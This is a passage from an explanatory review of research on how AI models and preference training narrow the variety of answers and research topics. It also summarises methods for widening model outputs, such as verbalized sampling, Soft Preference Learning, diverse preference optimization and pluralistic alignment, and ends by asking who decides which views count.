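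*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports a different trend in 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, by 18.9 per cent on one measure, but papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those from the previous decade. A paper can use a wider range of words while sharing more phrases with other papers. The paper suggests that authors adopt AI unevenly and edit what it writes, so published prose may be less uniform than a model's own output.

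### AI and the range of research topics

Studies of research topics come closer to measuring what people know. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. It used embeddings of the papers to compare the range of topics covered by equal-sized samples. The range was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work.

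The 4.63 per cent figure is the difference in topic range between AI papers and other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so the result does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63 per cent less ground, although the abstract describes AI as shrinking the range of topics that science studies. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, such as systems that classify images, rather than chatbots, and preference training could not have caused this pattern in the decades before chatbots existed. The older methods work best where data are plentiful, and Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in which topics used them.

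In a smaller study, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to sort 69,209 health informatics papers by whether AI had probably helped to write them. Papers classified as AI-assisted covered fewer topics each and were closer to the typical content of those topics. However, they cited more references, from a wider range of topics.

AI-assisted papers more often had first authors from countries where English is not the main language, so differences between authors could explain some of the pattern. Feng and colleagues also say that their analysis cannot show whether papers have become more concentrated over time.

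### Forces that work against narrowing

People can look for what chatbots leave out. In Peterson's simulation, the harm was smaller when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of a related problem, Rogers' paradox. Copying is easier than learning for oneself, but copiers discover nothing new, so the ability to copy can leave a population no better off. Adding an AI system to copy from did not change this. The population did benefit when people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves. This correction works best when failures are obvious. A programmer soon notices that copied code does not run, but someone who reads a one-sided account of a policy may never find out what it omitted.

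Competition between models can also help, provided that the models differ in what they leave out. So can fresh human writing. When Hodel and West replaced 10 per cent of the AI-written training text with original Wikipedia text in each round, the models generally did better, and the single model gained most. Text written without AI is becoming harder to find, at least in biomedical research. But a paper polished by AI can still report a new experiment, so AI-assisted writing can add new information to the feedback loop even when its style is familiar.

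Newer models may also leave out less, since most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested covered more distinct claims in later versions. This would move the cut-off in Peterson's model outwards, and cheap AI did little harm in that model when it left out only the rarest knowledge.

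## Tests of ways to widen the answers

Researchers have tried to widen models' answers by changing the prompt, the training and the system around the model. Several methods make a model's answers differ more from one another with little loss of quality, but few of the tests measure whether a single answer gives its reader more options or views. Each method changes a possible cause of the narrowing, so its results are also evidence about what caused it.

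### Three aims that can conflict

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024 as aims for a model. Under Overton pluralism, one answer sets out all the reasonable views on a subject. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer in proportion to how common that view is in some population. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from the perspective that the user or situation calls for, and personalisation is one form of this.

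*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the distributional aim as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is how often people in the reference group g give that answer. The other two aims have no such target. An Overton answer has to include each defensible view, however many people hold it, and a steerable model has to represent the requested view faithfully.

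Suppose a thousand people ask whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and 55 per cent of residents support the charge.

| Aim | What the thousand people receive | What each reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The same two-sided answer | Both sides |
| Distributional | 550 answers for the charge and 450 against | One side, chosen by chance |
| Steerable | The side each person asks for | The requested side |

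Answers that vary across the public can still leave each reader with only one side, as with Model A and Model B earlier. Steerability helps people who know which view they want to hear, but it does not determine the answer people get when they state no preference.

One system can pursue more than one aim, for instance by giving both sides by default and arguing for one on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites the argument that ordinary training is already compatible with the Overton aim, because long chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives. Researchers still need separate evidence for each aim, because a model that changes its answer when told to speak as a farmer may be caricaturing farmers' views.

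### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that a model trained towards typical answers gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but a range of jokes when asked for a distribution, because a range is the most typical answer to that request.

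The tests covered poems, stories and jokes, and used models from several companies. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100.

| | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a plain list without probabilities achieved 59 per cent of that gain for stories, 66 per cent for poems and 89 per cent for jokes, so the probabilities accounted for less than half of the gain in each case.

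Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling on poems at successive stages of Tülu 3. With single requests, diversity was 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, which was 23.8 per cent of the base model's level. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed near 30 throughout, and the DPO model retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. The model could therefore still produce much of the variety that seemed to disappear during preference training, though it no longer did so by default.

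Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. They measured diversity coverage, which is the sum of the quality scores of a model's distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The table shows coverage after 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended requests.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 24.8% | 26.1% |
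| The same, with probabilities | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| The same, without probabilities | 16.9% | 24.6% |

Adding probabilities to the plain list prompt lowered coverage, and removing them from the original verbalized sampling prompt made little difference. The comparison covers only two models, and the measures differ. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how far apart the answers were, while Liu and colleagues counted distinct good answers. Even so, both sets of results suggest that asking for several answers at once accounts for most of the added variety.

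Longer lists lower the average quality of answers. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt from randomly chosen models. They got about 14 distinct answers when they requested each one separately and about 28 when they asked for lists, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers further down a list were worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that the basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

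A list helps someone who reads only one reply, because the reply contains several answers. That benefit disappears if an app generates five answers and displays one. The mix of answers may also reflect how often writers mention things. When Claude 4 Sonnet estimated the probability of naming each US state, its estimates closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. If the same applies to policy, verbalized sampling would favour the proposals that web text mentions most and neglect unfamiliar ones.

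### Changing the training objective

Soft Preference Learning alters the part of the objective that, in Slocum and colleagues' analysis, magnifies majorities. It replaces the single coefficient of the KL penalty with one for variety and one for closeness to the reference model, and maximises

average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the trained model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which rises when the model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Setting α equal to β restores the standard objective. If a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, the optimum is

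π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ]^(β/α) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/α)

When α is 1, the last factor is the raters' odds. So if the reference model favours neither answer, an 80/20 split among raters stays 80/20 in the model's answers, which is proportional representation.

A low β also limits the effect of a lopsided reference model. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of raters preferred one answer, but the reference model was 99 times as likely to give the other one. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the new objective produces the preferred answer 72 per cent of the time. That is much closer to the raters' 80 per cent than the standard objective came at either β = 1 or β = 0.1.

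Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then compared 16 answers to each of 500 requests on three measures of quality and three of diversity. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature. DPO's text turned into nonsense at high temperatures, but text from Soft Preference Learning stayed readable because the method spreads probability over whole answers instead of single tokens.

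The researchers widened the answers by changing the objective, which supports the theory that the objective itself contributes to narrowing. But quality fell as α increased, perhaps because proportional representation also preserves raters' mistakes. The best results came from settings between the standard objective and α = 1. Even with proportional representation, a person who reads only one answer gets either the majority's view or the minority's, unless that answer contains both.

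GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that every good answer becomes equally probable. In their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation, an answer counts as good if its reward reaches a threshold. Its new reward is

r(z) + β log[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

where z is the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the formula for the standard optimum, this bonus exactly cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up with the same probability.

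In the earlier example, standard training at β = 0.1 left a common correct answer fifteen times as frequent as a rare one. A bonus of 0.27 for the rare answer gives each a share of about 50 per cent.

When a model had to write either 1 or 2, many runs with the new rewards produced the two numbers almost equally often. The gains were smaller on creative requests, where two versions of the new method averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers, compared with just under 4 for the standard algorithms. The margins of error were about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In a drug-discovery test, the method found more high-scoring molecules, but they did not cover a wider range of chemical structures.

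The method makes acceptable texts equally probable, but this doesn't make views equally probable, because many texts can express the same view. If a model can produce 900 acceptable texts in favour of the road charge and 100 against it, making all 1,000 equally probable would yield nine texts in favour for every one against. To treat views equally, someone has to decide which texts express the same view.

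### Training on rarer answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO objective but change how the pairs of answers are chosen. They sample many answers to a request, score them with a reward model, and form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one. They then train the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group to the most common answer in the low-scoring group.

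In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and occupation. The untrained model chose "Astrid" more than 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary DPO, which only contrasted correctly formatted answers with faulty ones, made the invented people less varied. The new pairs produced up to 45.6 per cent more diversity than ordinary DPO, at similar quality. Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6 per cent gain in diversity for stories.

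Since the objective was the same, the choice of training pairs must have made the difference. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3, where the effect of a training method depended on its data. But this way of choosing pairs can only promote answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives low scores to answers that take an unfamiliar political position, those answers never enter the high-scoring group, however rare they are.

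*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently under numbered roles. During training, the model answers each request under six roles, and each answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if it is good enough. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training.

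Across several creative and scientific tasks, answers from the numbered roles had an embedding diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best model trained by Lanchantin and colleagues' method. The comparison favours the roles because their training directly rewarded embedding distance. The model answers as usual when the prompt has no role number, so a user who gets an ordinary reply doesn't benefit. A chatbot could, however, use the roles to collect six answers and combine them.

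Other researchers try to prevent supervised fine-tuning from narrowing a model's answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) add a short description of topic, genre and similar features before each document in pretraining. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write an answer that fits a given description, but it is not trained on which description to choose. When someone makes a request, the model first generates a description and then writes the answer.

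At best, this cut the loss of diversity to a sixth of that caused by ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85 per cent of the diversity gap with its base model. Adding fine-tuning examples made ordinary models less varied, but did not have this effect on models trained with the method. This is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning data can make answers less varied even without preference training. Prompting ordinary fine-tuned models for several stories at once made the stories more varied but did not restore the base model's variety.

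One drawback is that developers must annotate the pretraining data and train the model from scratch. Another is that each reader still gets one story, though the stories vary more from reader to reader.

### Setting a share for each view

None of these training methods lets a developer choose how often a particular view appears. Dierking and colleagues add such a choice to RLHF. The developer sets a target share q(s) for each perspective s, and training penalises the model when its actual shares differ from the target. If γ is the strength of this penalty and β the strength of the usual KL penalty, the optimal share is

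p\*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+γ)) × q(s)^(γ/(β+γ))

where p_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. Dierking and colleagues prove that the new penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, the relative probabilities stay as RLHF would set them.

Consider the 80/20 split again, with a neutral reference model, β = 0.1 and a target of half the answers for each side.

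| Strength of the new penalty (γ) | Majority's share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 80% |
| 9.9 | 53% |

A weak penalty barely restores the minority's view, because ordinary RLHF favours the majority so heavily.

In the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, one language model identifies requests that involve the disputed value and another rates the position each answer takes. Dierking and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B in two settings. They rewarded the model for favouring one side of a cultural value and set a target spread of positions on a different value. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target on the second. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and have not tested whether the method preserves steerability.

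The practical version also pools its ratings across all relevant requests. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall balance matters more in practice than whether the model varies its position when someone repeats a question. But a model could then meet a 50/50 target for individualism and collectivism by always giving the individualist answer about work and the collectivist answer about family. Someone who asked only about work would never see a collectivist answer.

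### Changing the system around the model

Some remedies keep the general model unchanged but alter how it is used or what it is combined with. Peter and colleagues asked four commercial models to brainstorm the most varied climate solutions they could before giving a one-sentence answer. The final answers defaulted to renewable energy and energy efficiency less often, but most still omitted alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches, and fewer mentioned clean transport. The researchers scored only the final sentence, so a user who could read the brainstorming might learn more than these results suggest.

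ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about climate, mentioned topics at rates closer to the base models' rates, though it also neglected alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialised models. A single specialised model cannot establish this, because ClimateGPT also differs from the other models in ways unrelated to its speciality. The result suggests, however, that the choice of fine-tuning data can preserve topics that general post-training tends to remove.

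Another option is to send each question to the model that should answer it best. Liu and colleagues trained a program, called a router, to choose among 18 open models. On their main set of requests, it reached 26.3 per cent diversity coverage, compared with 23.8 per cent for the best single model. Always choosing the best model for each request would have reached 33.0 per cent. Answering took two to three times as long, mainly because the router often chose larger models. On a second set of requests, the same router did not significantly outperform the best single model.

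When the best models were chosen for each request, splitting the 50 answers between two models gave slightly higher coverage than using one, but adding a third brought no gain. These figures describe sets of 50 answers, so they are weak evidence of what a reader would learn from a single reply.

Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, addresses that reader more directly. A general model works with several models trained on text from different communities, and another model merges their contributions into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running several models for every question adds complexity and delay, and instead pursues the Overton aim by training one model. Adding search results is a simpler way to bring in outside material, and it made models' claims more varied in Wright and colleagues' audit.

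Personalisation could widen or narrow what a person learns. A chatbot that knows a student has little money can mention the Pell Grant, while one that knows a driver dislikes road charges can leave out the arguments for them. Both make answers more varied across the public, so both would score as improvements on a measure of pooled diversity. Peter and colleagues warn that personalisation could create echo chambers even narrower than the models' shared defaults. Their prompts contained no information about users, so they did not test this.

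### Who decides which views count

All of these methods require someone to decide what to widen. Some use a reward model to set the quality threshold, and in stance-distribution matching a developer chooses the target shares. For a distributional model, someone must also choose which population it should represent. City residents might support a road charge that commuters from outside the city oppose, and a company whose chatbot serves both groups has no neutral way to choose between their surveys.

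The difficult part of writing an Overton answer is deciding which views are reasonable. Counting supporters does not settle this, because many people can believe something false or be unaware of a sound proposal. Peter and colleagues caution that maximising diversity could bring back the toxic material that post-training is meant to remove. They want to prevent the loss of valuable topics, but acknowledge that this raises the question of who decides what is valuable.

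Developers largely make these decisions, and some publish their rules. OpenAI used the February 2025 version of its Model Spec (it had issued a newer one by August 2026) to tell its models to describe the significant views on contested subjects fairly and to give more attention to better-supported ones. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to be willing to make the best case for views it does not hold. Both companies thus want their models to present the range of reasonable views by default (Overton pluralism) and to reflect a particular view on request (steerability).

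The model must still judge which questions are contested and which views are significant. It must also be able to present those views when a rule requires it. One-sided training weakened this ability in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. To test these policies, outside testers could ask a model for the main options on a disputed question, compare its answers with a list that people of differing views had agreed on beforehand, and record which options were missing.
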